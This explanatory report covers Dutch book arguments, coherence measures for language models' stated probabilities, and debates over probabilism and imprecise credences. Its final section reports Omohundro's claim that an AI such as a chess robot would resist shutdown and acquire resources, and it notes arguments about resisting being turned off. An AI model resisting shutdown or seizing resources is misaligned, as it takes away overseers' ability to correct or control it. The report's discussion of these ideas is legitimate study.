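# Dutch Books and Advanced AI: Should an AI System's Probabilities Be Required to Resist Exploitation by Bettors?

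## What is a Dutch book, and when is a probability assignment exposed to one?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that one party would accept individually at its own stated odds, but that together guarantee it a loss. The idea comes from the philosophy of probability, where it supports the best-known argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Economists and computer scientists have recently applied it to AI systems. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, observe that people increasingly consult language models about life decisions that depend on probabilities, and may simply trust that the model's estimates are consistent with one another. If they aren't, a bettor who treats the estimates as prices could guarantee a profit. Whether anyone should expect or require an advanced system to rule this out depends on what counts as an opportunity for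 exploitation and how large the opportunity is.

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. Imagine a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 otherwise. A party's betting price is the price at which it will buy or sell that ticket. Hájek explains in *Dutch Book Arguments* that these arguments assume a party's betting price equals its credence, so someone with credence 0.6 in rain is equally willing to buy or sell the rain ticket at 0.6. The assumption is open to question, but the mathematics needs only the prices. Nobody trades tickets with a language model at the probabilities it states, so Andrews and Sarkar treat the "profit" from such trades as a measure of how badly those probabilities conflict.

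The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at the idea independently. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, and it was published posthumously in 1931. De Finetti lectured on the subject in Paris in 1935 and published the lectures in 1937 (dates from Galavotti, *The notion of subjective probability*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned only in passing that a book could be made against someone with inconsistent beliefs. De Finetti, in *La prévision* (1937), called degrees of belief "coherent" if they are safe from such a book. The origin of "Dutch" is uncertain. Hájek finds the term in print by 1955, in a paper that attributes it to bookmakers, and regards the story about canny Dutch merchants as speculation. In this report, the AI system posts the odds, as a bookmaker does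 at a racetrack, and the bettor is whoever chooses bets against the system at those odds.

Suppose a system gives a claim A probability 0.6 and, in answer to a separate question, gives not-A probability 0.5. A bettor sells the system half a ticket on A for 0.30 and half a ticket on not-A for 0.25, collecting 0.55. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so the bettor pays out 0.50 on one half-ticket and keeps 0.05 whether or not A is true. The gross stake is the sum of the sizes of all the bets, counting purchases and sales alike. Here it is one half plus one half, so the sure gain is 0.05 per unit of gross stake.

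Neither purchase looks bad given the system's own credences. With credence 0.6 in A, the system values half a ticket on A at 0.30, and with credence 0.5 in not-A, it values half a ticket on not-A at 0.25. The loss appears only when someone adds the two purchases together. The bettor needs no opinion about A and no information the system lacks.

### The axioms, and a book for each violation

For finitely many claims, three axioms define a probability assignment. No claim has a probability below 0 (non-negativity). A tautology, a claim true in every possible case, has probability 1 (normalisation). And if two claims X and Y cannot both be true, the probability of "X or Y" is the probability of X plus the probability of Y (finite additivity). Hájek and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both give a recipe for punishing each violation, which in terms of whole tickets comes to this:

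| The system's prices | What the bettor does | Sure gain |
|---|---|---|
| A negative price, −n, for some claim | Buys the ticket, so that the system pays n to be rid of it | At least n |
| A price t below 1 for a tautology | Buys the ticket, which is certain to pay 1 | 1 − t |
| A price t above 1 for a tautology | Sells the ticket | t − 1 |
| Prices p for X, q for Y and r for "X or Y", with r above p + q | Sells "X or Y", buys X and buys Y | r − (p + q) |
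| The same claims, with r below p + q | Buys "X or Y", sells X and sells Y | (p + q) − r |

The additivity books work because the payouts cancel. If X is true, the tickets on X and on "X or Y" both pay 1, and the bettor holds one and owes on the other. The same happens if Y is true, and if neither is true, no ticket pays. The bettor therefore keeps the difference in purchase prices, collected at the start. Since the book uses three tickets, the gain per unit of gross stake is a third of that difference.

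Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a real model, which estimated the chance that a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations, would fall in various ranges. Its estimates were 0.4000 for the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 for 0 to 1, and 0.8167 for −1 to 1. The first two sum to only 0.7833, so a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one gains about 0.011 whatever the return is.

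The example of 0.6 and 0.5 includes no price for a tautology or an "or" claim, but it still conflicts with the axioms. "A or not-A" is a tautology, so normalisation requires its price to be 1, while additivity requires 1.1. Any price the system gave it would violate at least one of the two axioms. So when a system has priced only some claims, it is useful to define its stated probabilities as coherent if they fit at least one probability distribution over all the possible outcomes, since such a distribution also covers the claims it has not priced.

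De Finetti extended the method to conditional probabilities using a bet with a refund clause. A ticket on X given Y pays 1 if both are true and 0 if only Y is true; if Y is false, the seller refunds the price. Suppose the system prices this ticket at c, a ticket on "X and Y" at x, and a ticket on Y at y, and that cy is greater than x. The bettor then sells the conditional ticket, buys one ticket on "X and Y", and sells c tickets on Y. If Y is false, the bettor refunds c and owes nothing else. If Y is true, the bettor keeps c from the conditional ticket but pays out c on the tickets for Y. If X is also true, the bettor owes 1 on the conditional ticket and collects 1 from the ticket on "X and Y". The bettor gains cy − x in every case. If cy is less than x, the bettor profits by reversing the trades. The only safe price is therefore x divided by y, the textbook formula for conditional probability.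 This argument constrains only prices quoted at a single moment, not how they should change when the system learns that Y is true.

### The theorem and its converse

According to the Dutch book theorem, any set of betting prices that violates the probability axioms allows a Dutch book. The theorem alone gives no reason to obey the axioms, because it does not rule out that bettors who obey them are just as vulnerable. Hájek compares it to a warning that anyone who breaks a rule will eventually die, even though people who follow the rule will die too.

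The converse theorem is that if betting prices obey the probability axioms, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved it independently in 1955. To prove it for a finite set of bets, suppose the prices come from some probability distribution over the outcomes. Each ticket's expected payout under that distribution equals its price, so every bet, and any finite collection of bets, has an expected gain of zero. A collection that lost money in every outcome would have an expected gain below zero, so no such collection exists.

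Together, the two results show that the probabilities stated for any finite list of claims admit no Dutch book if and only if they extend to a probability distribution (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). So if a bettor's search for a sure win fails, no other consistency check on the same probabilities can find a violation of the probability axioms.

In these theorems, a "sure" loss is a loss in every outcome on an agreed list, assuming the parties place and settle the bets. The list has to match the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example "nothing is both red and green all over", which is a necessary truth but not a tautology of propositional logic. A party could price a ticket on it at 0.9, satisfy a version of the axioms that covers only tautologies, and still lose for certain to anyone who bought the ticket. Kemeny and Lehman also allowed only finitely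 many bets. Neither the mismatch nor the limit on bets is a problem when an evaluator builds the claims from a fixed set of outcomes, such as ranges of a stock return. The mismatch becomes serious when the logical relations are hard to work out, as in mathematics.

*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) uses a geometric picture of the equivalence. Each possible outcome becomes a list of ones and zeros recording which claims are true. For A and not-A there are two outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent assignments are exactly the weighted averages of these points, which here form the straight line between them, where the two numbers sum to 1. The system's answer, (0.6, 0.5), lies off this line, and its distance from the line determines how much a bettor can win.

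### How much a bettor can take

Take claims $E_1, \dots, E_n$ whose logical relations the bettor knows, and let $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_m$ be the outcomes: the finest cases the claims can distinguish, exactly one of which will come about. Three more symbols complete the set-up:

- $M_{ij}$ is 1 if claim $E_i$ is true in outcome $\omega_j$, and 0 if it is false.
- $p_i$ is the probability the system states for $E_i$.
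- $b_i$ is the number of tickets on $E_i$ that the bettor buys. A negative number means tickets that the bettor sells.

A ticket on $E_i$ costs $p_i$ and pays $M_{ij}$, so in outcome $\omega_j$ the bettor's total gain is the sum of $b_i(M_{ij} - p_i)$ over all the claims. The guaranteed profit, $G(p)$, is the best worst case that a bettor can arrange with a gross stake of at most 1:

$$G(p) \;=\; \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \,\le\, 1} \;\; \min_{j} \;\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i \,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

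Without the cap, the figure would be useless, because a bettor who can win 0.05 could win 5 by making every bet a hundred times larger. $G(p)$ is never negative, because the bettor can decline to bet.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, for which standard algorithms exist. In the usual form, the quantity to maximise is the worst-case gain $g$, subject to the constraint that the gain in each of the $m$ outcomes is at least $g$. Its inputs are the stated probabilities and the truth table, so we can compute the measure without knowing which claims are true, even for questions that will take years to settle.

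In the running example the best stakes are $b = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, meaning the bettor sells half a ticket on each of A and not-A. If A is true, the bettor loses half of 0.4 on A and gains half of 0.5 on not-A, for a net gain of 0.05. If A is false, the bettor gains half of 0.6 on A and loses half of 0.5 on not-A, again for a net gain of 0.05. Uneven stakes do worse. For example, a bettor who sold 0.6 of a ticket on A and 0.4 of a ticket on not-A would gain 0.16 if A were false but lose 0.04 if it were true.

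$G(p)$ can also be described without reference to betting. It equals the largest gap, on any one claim, between the stated probabilities and the nearest coherent ones, where "nearest" means making that largest gap as small as possible. It is easy to show half of this equality, that the guaranteed profit per unit of gross stake cannot exceed the gap. Suppose some coherent assignment is within 0.05 of the stated one on every claim. At the coherent prices, no bettor has a sure gain. Switching to the stated prices changes the cost of each ticket by at most 0.05, so it improves the bettor's position by at most 0.05 per unit of gross stake.

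That the bettor can always win the whole gap takes a further argument, which Andrews and Sarkar give in an appendix. Imagine an opponent who chooses the outcome so as to hurt the bettor, and let this opponent mix outcomes with probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$. Mixing does not help the opponent, because an average is never lower than its lowest entry, so the value of the game is still $G(p)$. Under the mixture, claim $E_i$ has the coherent probability $q_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j$, and the bettor's expected gain is the sum of $b_i(q_i - p_i)$. That expression is linear in the stakes and linear in the mixture. The minimax theorem therefore applies, and the value stays the same if the opponent has to reveal the mixture first. A bettor who has seen the mixture puts the entire stake on the claim where $q_i$ and $p_i$ differ most, and gains exactly that difference. The opponent's best reply is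 to pick the mixture whose largest difference is smallest:

$$G(p) \;=\; \min_{\pi} \; \max_{i} \; \Big| \sum_{j=1}^{m} M_{ij}\,\pi_j - p_i \Big|$$

For A and not-A, a mixture that gives A probability $x$ leaves gaps of $|x - 0.6|$ and $|(1 - x) - 0.5|$. The larger gap is smallest at $x = 0.55$, so the nearest coherent assignment is 0.55 and 0.45, and the gap is again 0.05.

De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, had proved a more general version that also covers conditional probabilities and beliefs stated as intervals. In the interval case, a party has a lower price at which it will buy a bet and a higher one at which it will sell. If a system will pay no more than 0.55 for a bet on A and 0.45 for a bet on not-A, a bettor cannot profit by selling it both, even if the system's own selling prices are 0.6 and 0.5.

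The second description makes it easy to judge how much small errors matter. Andrews and Sarkar told their models to answer to four decimal places. Rounding then moves a number by at most 0.00005, so rounding alone could expose a coherent forecaster to a guaranteed profit of at most 0.00005. A profit clearly above that means the answers conflict by more than rounding can explain.

The sure loss can also be divided by quantities other than the gross stake. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, used several, depending on whose point of view they took. In the running example, if each trade is counted separately, the sure loss of 0.05 is one eleventh of the 0.55 that the system could lose on its two purchases, and one ninth of the 0.45 that the bettor could lose on the two sales. De Bona and Finger also consider a bettor who may trade up to one whole ticket on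 every claim. That bettor wins 0.10, the sum of the two gaps.

The choice affects more than the units. If a system makes the 0.6 and 0.5 mistake on two unrelated topics, the profit per unit of gross stake is still 0.05, because splitting a fixed stake between the topics wins no more than betting it all on one. Under the one-ticket-per-claim rule, the profit doubles. $G(p)$ therefore measures how bad the worst conflict is but does not measure how many conflicts there are.

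### What the guaranteed profit leaves out

A coherent probability assignment can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is coherent, as Andrews and Sarkar point out, so no bettor can construct a Dutch book against it. But a bettor who knows something about stocks will still do very well against it.

The two are still linked, as de Finetti knew. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, recall that he had a second argument for coherence, which replaced bets with a penalty for inaccuracy and picks out the same assignments as the first. The penalty is the squared distance between each stated probability and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. With probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A, the system's total penalty is 0.41 if A is true and 0.61 if A is false. With 0.55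 and 0.45, it would be lower in both cases, at 0.405 and 0.605. The theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) extends this result to other proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster for reporting its actual credence. Under these rules, every incoherent forecast has a coherent rival that scores better in every outcome, and no coherent forecast has such a rival.

The improvement is small, though, and coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. A system that assigned 0.05 to A and 0.95 to not-A would be coherent, but if A were true, its penalty would be 1.805, more than four times that of the incoherent answer.

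A system can also be calibrated, meaning that claims it gives probability p turn out true about a fraction p of the time, without being coherent. In Kato's example, a system gives A probability 1 whenever A is true and 0 whenever it is false, but always gives not-A probability 0.5. If A is true in half of all cases, both kinds of answer are calibrated. Yet in each case the two probabilities sum to 1.5 or 0.5, so a bettor can make a sure profit of 0.25 per unit of gross stake. Calibration of each answer ensures only that the average probabilities for A and not-A are coherent, and here both averages are 0.5.

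The size of the guaranteed profit also depends on which claims the system has priced. Adding claims never lowers it, because a bettor can ignore the new tickets. If the system prices only A, at 0.6, the guaranteed profit is zero, as it is for any single uncertain claim priced between 0 and 1. Adding not-A at 0.5 raises it to 0.05. If the system also gives "A and B" a probability of 0.8, a bettor can sell half a ticket on that claim and half a ticket on not-A. The two claims cannot both be true, so the bettor collects 0.65 and pays out at most 0.50, for a sure profit of 0.15. A result of zero therefore applies only to the claims on the list, and two systems can be meaningfully compared only if both priced the same list.

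Finally, the measure describes a model's answers, which Andrews and Sarkar warn may or may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. This makes no difference to a bettor, who trades at the stated prices either way. It does matter to anyone who wants to infer from a Dutch book that the system's view of the world is confused, because the confusion might arise in the reporting. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) offers some evidence that this can happen. It reports that small classifiers trained to read a forecasting model's internal activations recovered a well-calibrated level of confidence that the model's stated probability distorted.

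The distortion seems to shrink as models improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to infer a model's underlying belief about a case from many different responses and measure how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability retains. For the best models, it retained over 90 per cent. The stated probability was a significantly worse summary for weak models, and their inferred beliefs were much less coherently related to what the models did.

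## Does a sure loss show that beliefs are irrational?

The Dutch book theorem is an undisputed fact about prices, but philosophers dispute the argument that uses it to support probabilism, the view that anyone whose credences break the probability axioms is irrational.

Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, lays out the argument in three premises. The first, Ramsey's Thesis, turns the usual assumption that betting prices equal credences into a rule that a person must buy a ticket priced below their credence, must refuse one priced above it, and may do either when the two are equal. The second is the Dutch book theorem. The third, the Domination Thesis, is that credences are irrational if they oblige a person to make choices that are certain to turn out worse than others the person could have made. Probabilism follows from these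 three premises, so a critic has to reject the first or the third.

### Objections to the betting argument

The simplest objection is that a person can refuse to bet. Someone with credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A loses nothing by refusing, and may never meet a bettor clever enough to exploit the mistake. In reply, Jackson and Pargetter (1976) considered people who must post prices and let an opponent decide which bets they take. Incoherent prices look foolish in that situation, and the hope was to extend the verdict to people who can refuse. But when someone is forced to bet, the best price to post can differ from the most reasonable credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a person who knows that a claim is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood and has no idea which. A price of 0.5 is certain to be wrong and a price of 0 or 1 might be exactly right, so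 the person may do better to post 0 or 1, even though a credence of 0.5 seems to fit their evidence better.

Norton argues in *Why Not Bayes* that refusing to bet is often the rational response. Suppose a person has no grounds for favouring any of three possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and regards each as no better and no worse supported than its negation. Each possibility has a ticket that pays 1 if it is true. If the person priced each ticket at 0.5, a bettor could sell them all three for 1.50 and pay out only 1. Norton attributes this loss to the willingness to bet rather than to the beliefs. He accepts that the argument applies to insurers and futures traders, who must put a price on uncertainty.

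A second objection is that bets can each be fair without being fair together. In the encyclopedia's example, a person has 4 dollars and needs 2 for the bus home. They would pay 2 for either of two gambles, but not for both, because losing both would mean walking. De Finetti's remedy was to keep the stakes small. Another is to measure the bets in utility, which reflects everything the person values, so that the payoffs already account for having to walk.

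These remedies deal with the bus fare, but a person who cares about the net result of all their trades can still object. After buying half a ticket on A for 0.30, they can see that buying half a ticket on not-A for 0.25 would guarantee them a net loss of 0.05. The bettor needs them to judge the second purchase as if they had never made the first. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* raises the same difficulty for the additivity axiom, where the book needs three bets. It is serious there because the conclusion depends so heavily on the package assumption. If X and Y cannot both be true, a ticket on each pays exactly what one ticket on "X or Y" pays. Anyone who values the pair at the sum of the two prices, and gives equal payouts equal value, has already accepted additivity.

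Hájek objects that whenever incoherent prices allow a Dutch book, reversing every trade gives the believer a sure profit. Suppose the believer's prices are 0.6 and 0.5 for two claims, exactly one of which must be true. A generous bettor could buy half a ticket on each claim from the believer, who would collect 0.55, pay out 0.50 and keep 0.05. If possible sure losses count against incoherence, possible sure gains seem to count equally in its favour.

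Hájek also supplied the repair, which is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent believer with credences of 0.55 and 0.45 considers selling tickets at 0.6 and 0.5 better than fair, so they accept both trades and gain the same 0.05. Coherent and incoherent believers can now both make sure gains, but only incoherent believers can suffer sure losses. The proof of the converse theorem still applies, because every bet a coherent believer accepts is fair or better by their own credences.

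Norton objects more generally that any proof of probabilism must assume what it sets out to prove. The premises of a valid deduction are at least as strong as its conclusion, so they must already contain probabilities somewhere. As stated, this objection applies to every valid proof, and proofs still persuade people who find the premises easier to accept than the conclusion. Norton therefore tries to show where the probabilities enter, and locates them in the notion of a fair bet. Suppose someone buys a long series of tickets on similar claims at price q, and a fraction r of the claims turn out true. The buyer gains r − q per ticket on average, and the seller gains q − r. The price is fair to both sides only if q equals r, and frequencies obey the probability axioms, so fair prices must obey them too. A defender can accept all of this, because it shows only that prices which really are fair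 obey the axioms. A believer may think prices are fair when they are not, and a Dutch book exposes that mistake.

Brian Hedden found a more damaging version of the circularity. Ramsey's Thesis sets the price of a ticket on A from the credence in A alone. Someone deciding whether to buy half a ticket for 0.30 would normally also consider how likely they are to lose. With credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A, the possible gain of 0.20 adds 0.12 and the possible loss of 0.30 subtracts 0.15, so the purchase has an expected value of −0.03. Half a ticket on not-A at 0.25 has an expected value of −0.025. A believer who calculates this way declines both, and the bettor gets nothing. In general, the two methods agree only if the credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1, which is part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

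Pettigrew replies that expected value is an unreliable guide for incoherent believers, because the bet it favors can depend on how they divide up the possibilities. In one of his examples, a person has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but also 0.2 each in windy rain and calm rain, and 0.3 each in windy and calm dry weather. He should bet on rain if he calculates expected value over the first two possibilities, but against it if he uses the other four. Pettigrew suggests that such a person may use either expected value or Ramsey's Thesis, and that credences are defective if they merely permit a sure loss. Hedden calls the credences in such cases irrational, which preserves the expected-value rule but concedes that something is wrong with at least some incoherent beliefs.

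### The loss as a symptom

Many defenders of the argument say it was always about inconsistency, not money. Ramsey first objected that an incoherent person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", and only then mentioned the cunning bettor. Brian Skyrms reads the Dutch book as a dramatic illustration of this inconsistency. Suppose X and Y cannot both be true, and a person values a ticket on each at 0.30 but a ticket on "X or Y" at 0.70. The pair and the single ticket pay the same in every case, yet the person values the pair at 0.60 and the single ticket at 0.70. This conflict remains even if the person never bets or meets only generous bettors, so this reading avoids both the objection from refusal and Hájek's objection.

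Howson and Urbach tried to make the parallel with ordinary logical inconsistency exact. They identified a person's credence with the price the person regards as fair. By the Dutch book theorem, incoherent prices cannot all be fair, so an incoherent person holds opinions that cannot all be true. But a person can have credence 0.5 in a claim that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, while knowing that 0.5 is not a fair price for a bet on it. In 1996 David Christensen proposed a weaker link, in which credences "sanction" certain bets as fair, whatever the person thinks about fairness. To deal with packages of bets, he later restricted the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value every extra unit equally. He then inferred that if incoherent beliefs are defective in simple agents, they are defective in everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that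 inference because the fault in a simple agent may lie in the combination of beliefs and preferences.

Some violations of the probability axioms also involve no conflicting valuations. For example, a person who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem was proved might give it a credence of 0.9. This single credence violates any version of the axioms that requires certainty about mathematical truths. The encyclopedia concludes that if credences guide the evaluation of options in the idealised way the argument assumes, incoherence is a defect in those evaluations. This conditional claim is weaker than probabilism but survives the objections better.

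### The defence from accuracy

*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects the whole method of judging beliefs by the losses they lead to. The main rival defence of probabilism judges beliefs by how close they come to the truth. James Joyce published the best-known version in 1998, and Predd and colleagues strengthened it with a theorem on proper scoring rules.

Moving from credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total squared error by 0.005 whether A is true or false. The coherent pairs lie on the line between the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and (0.55, 0.45) is the point on that line closest to (0.6, 0.5). By Pythagoras, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.5) to either truth is the squared distance to (0.55, 0.45), which is 0.005, plus the squared distance from there to the truth. Moving to the line removes the 0.005 in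 both cases. Joyce argues that it is irrational to keep credences when others are certain to be more accurate.

The accuracy argument doesn't require anyone to buy or sell anything, so objections about refusing bets or generous bettors don't apply. But its result depends heavily on how error is measured. Measured as plain distance from the truth, the error of both pairs is 0.9 if A is true and 1.1 if A is false. For any two credences between 0 and 1 in A and not-A, the errors in these two cases sum to 2, so no pair can have a lower error than another in both cases. Defenders have a good reason to reject this measure, because it rewards exaggeration. A person with credence 0.6 in A would minimise their expected error by reporting 1. Norton regards the accuracy argument as circular too, with the probabilities hidden in the conditions on acceptable measures.

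Accuracy can also conflict with other virtues, such as fitting the evidence. Suppose the person knows that A has a chance of exactly 0.6. The sensible repair is to lower the credence in not-A to 0.4, but this raises the total error from 0.61 to 0.72 if A is false. The change that is certain to improve accuracy gives the wrong credence in A. So the argument can show that a pair of credences is faulty without showing which one to change.

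*Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* argues that both defences face a difficulty because "guaranteed" has several meanings. For example, George Orwell was Eric Blair, and on standard accounts of names this is necessarily true. Someone who has credence 0.9 in it and sells the ticket at the matching price loses money in every metaphysically possible world, but perhaps not in every world that their information leaves open. Each meaning of "guaranteed" leads to a different version of the axioms, and the essay finds no satisfactory way to choose among these versions or combine them. It concludes that neither theorem can justify a principle of rationality.

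### Beliefs without exact probabilities

In all these arguments, each credence is a single number. De Finetti also had to assume that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price would be willing to sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley built a theory without it in 1991. In Walley's theory, a person can have an imprecise credence, which is an interval from their buying price up to their selling price, and can decline to trade at any price in between.

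The usual reason for wanting intervals is that the evidence is thin. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. Spreading confidence evenly doesn't always help. In Richard von Mises' puzzle, a mixture contains between half as much wine as water and twice as much. Spreading confidence evenly over the ratio of wine to water gives a probability of one third that there is less wine than water, but spreading it evenly over the ratio of water to wine gives two thirds. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, holds that rational credences must not depend on such differences of presentation, must avoid sure loss and must allow learning, and argues that imprecise credences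 meet these three requirements better than exact ones.

Resisting Dutch books does not require exact probabilities, because intervals avoid sure loss when some coherent assignment fits inside them. Suppose a person will buy A at up to 0.5 and sell it at 0.6 or more, and will buy not-A at up to 0.4 and sell it at 0.5 or more. Assigning 0.55 to A and 0.45 to not-A fits both intervals. Every trade the person accepts is at least fair by that assignment, which again rules out a sure loss. If the person would instead pay up to 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A, no coherent assignment fits, and a bettor can profit for certain by selling them both bets.

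Avoiding a sure loss doesn't require informative probabilities either. Someone whose every interval runs from 0 to 1 accepts only bets they cannot lose, so they are safe but useless as a source of probabilities. The package objection also applies to Walley's theory. De Cooman's *Imprecise probabilities* lists the theory's rationality requirements, which include accepting the sum of any two gambles one accepts individually.

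### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks perfectly rational people have exact credences even about the stranger's bag. His argument uses two bets on a claim H, offered one after the other. The person offered them knows that both are coming, cares only about money and won't change their mind about H in between. On the first bet, they lose 10 dollars if H is true and win 15 if it is false. On the second, they win 15 dollars if H is true and lose 10 if it is false. Taking both earns 5 dollars whether or not H is true, so Elga holds that no rational person would refuse both.

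Anyone with an exact credence in H should want at least one of the bets, because the first is worth taking at any credence below 0.6 and the second at any credence above 0.4. Now suppose a person's credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of the first bet then lies anywhere between −5 and 12.5 dollars, and that of the second between −7.5 and 10. If the person may refuse either bet considered alone, they may refuse both and give up a sure gain of 5 dollars. This is not a Dutch book, because they end with the money they started with, but Elga objects that it is a bad choice.

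Defenders of intervals need a rule that forbids refusing both bets but still leaves some freedom of choice, and Elga objects to each candidate. Betting by the midpoint, 0.45, makes a 100-dollar ticket worth exactly 45 dollars, which restores the precision that intervals were supposed to avoid. Narrowing the interval to 0.6–0.8 after refusing the first bet changes one's opinion of H without new evidence. Another option is to require that the second choice fit with the first, as part of a plan or a sequence. But the second bet has the same consequences in every respect the person cares about, whether or not they were offered the first, so Elga sees no reason for the requirements of rationality to differ between the two situations.

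The most effective reply uses a cautious rule known as maximin, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected value, across the whole interval, is highest. A person who follows it can work backwards:

| After the first bet | Lowest expected value of taking the second | Lowest expected value of refusing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken | 5 | −5 | Take it |
| Refused | −7.5 | 0 | Refuse it |

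Taking the first bet therefore leads to a sure 5 dollars, and refusing it leads to nothing, so the person takes both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that maximin escapes his argument, but noted that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, shows that the escape works only if the person knows their own credences and is certain that they will choose rationally later, keep the same opinion of H and remember their first choice. Even then, they may refuse both bets under some more permissive rules, such as E-admissibility, which allows any option that is best according to at least one probability in the interval. Chandler also questions whether refusing both is irrational. Taking both is certain to pay more than taking neither, but the person is offered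 one bet at a time and never chooses between those two packages. Elga admits that he has no further argument for his premise and asks readers to imagine the case. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise find his assumptions too strong and argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, thinks the maximin reply misdescribes the people it is supposed to defend. Someone whose credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8 might buy a ticket at 0.45 on a whim, and might just as easily refuse it. If they have refused Elga's first bet, taking the second amounts to buying a ticket at 0.4, which is well inside that range. They therefore cannot predict what they will do about the second bet, so they cannot work backwards from it to decide on the first. Mahtani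 does not conclude that credences must be exact. The proposals about plans and sequences could still explain why someone whose bets are usually erratic would take at least one of these two, but defenders of those proposals would first have to answer Elga's objections.

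## Why expect advanced AI systems to be unexploitable?

Someone who wants to predict what advanced AI systems will be like can leave open whether incoherent credences are irrational. A system might lose its incoherence simply because incoherence is expensive. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. A system with incoherent credences will sometimes suffer losses it could have avoided.
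2. Strong, general optimisation removes avoidable losses that are cheap to find.
3. Advanced AI systems will have undergone strong, general optimisation.

It follows that advanced systems will not have incoherent credences that cause easily discovered losses. "Optimisation" here means anything that makes a system more capable, including training, developers' choices about which versions to keep, and changes the system makes to itself.

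The losses in premise 1 can occur without a cunning bettor. Suppose a system that manages a farm's money has credence 0.6 in rain on harvest day and 0.5 in no rain. Two firms, neither aware of the other, each offer it a contract. One costs 58 and pays 100 if it rains, and the other costs 48 and pays 100 if it doesn't. If the system judges each offer separately, it buys both, paying 106 and collecting 100 whether or not it rains.

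### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument about machines that rewrite themselves. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* that self-improvement leads systems to converge on a design derived from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Omohundro (2008) warned in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources unless its designers took great care.

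Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more general version of this argument in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. He imagines someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay 50 dollars for a taxi to whichever city they like better. After three rides they are back where they started and 150 dollars poorer. They may notice the waste and change their habits. If the traveller is an AI system, its programmers may notice the waste and correct it, or a training process that rewards results may favour versions of the system that stay put. The loss can be enough to prompt these changes even if no one objects to irrationality itself.

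The taxi example is about preferences, however, and Dutch book arguments constrain only credences. The traveller can know exactly where every taxi goes and what it costs, so that all their credences are 0 or 1 and coherent, and still lose 150 dollars. So even if the three premises are true, they establish only that an advanced system's probabilities will be coherent, not that it will have consistent preferences, maximise expected utility or resist being turned off. Those conclusions need separate arguments about preferences, which Yudkowsky's page also discusses.

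### How much the argument predicts

A system is unexploitable, relative to a class of bettors and a bound, if no bettor in that class can make a sure gain from it above that bound. The strongest conclusion someone might draw from the premises is that no possible bettor could make any sure gain from an advanced system. Advanced systems would then have no incoherent credences.

Yudkowsky rejects this conclusion because perfect coherence takes too much computation. Suppose A is a theorem and B is a lemma that helps greatly in proving it. If someone asks a system about A alone, it may not think of the lemma, and might answer 0.3. If they then ask about "A and B", the question suggests a proof, and the system might answer 0.5. But "A and B" cannot be more probable than A. A bettor could gain at least 0.20 by buying the ticket on A and selling the ticket on "A and B" if both prices were still open,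 but the system never held both opinions at the same time.

Yudkowsky considers two weaker predictions. The first is that advanced systems will strictly obey some limited form of Bayesian rationality that allows for uncertainty about logic. He finds this plausible but admits that not knowing what the limited form would be leaves a large gap. He therefore prefers to rely on the second, that humans will not be able to specify in advance any large violation of coherence. The system should be able to find and remove any violation simple enough for humans to predict, and a violation large enough for humans to care about should do enough damage to be worth removing.

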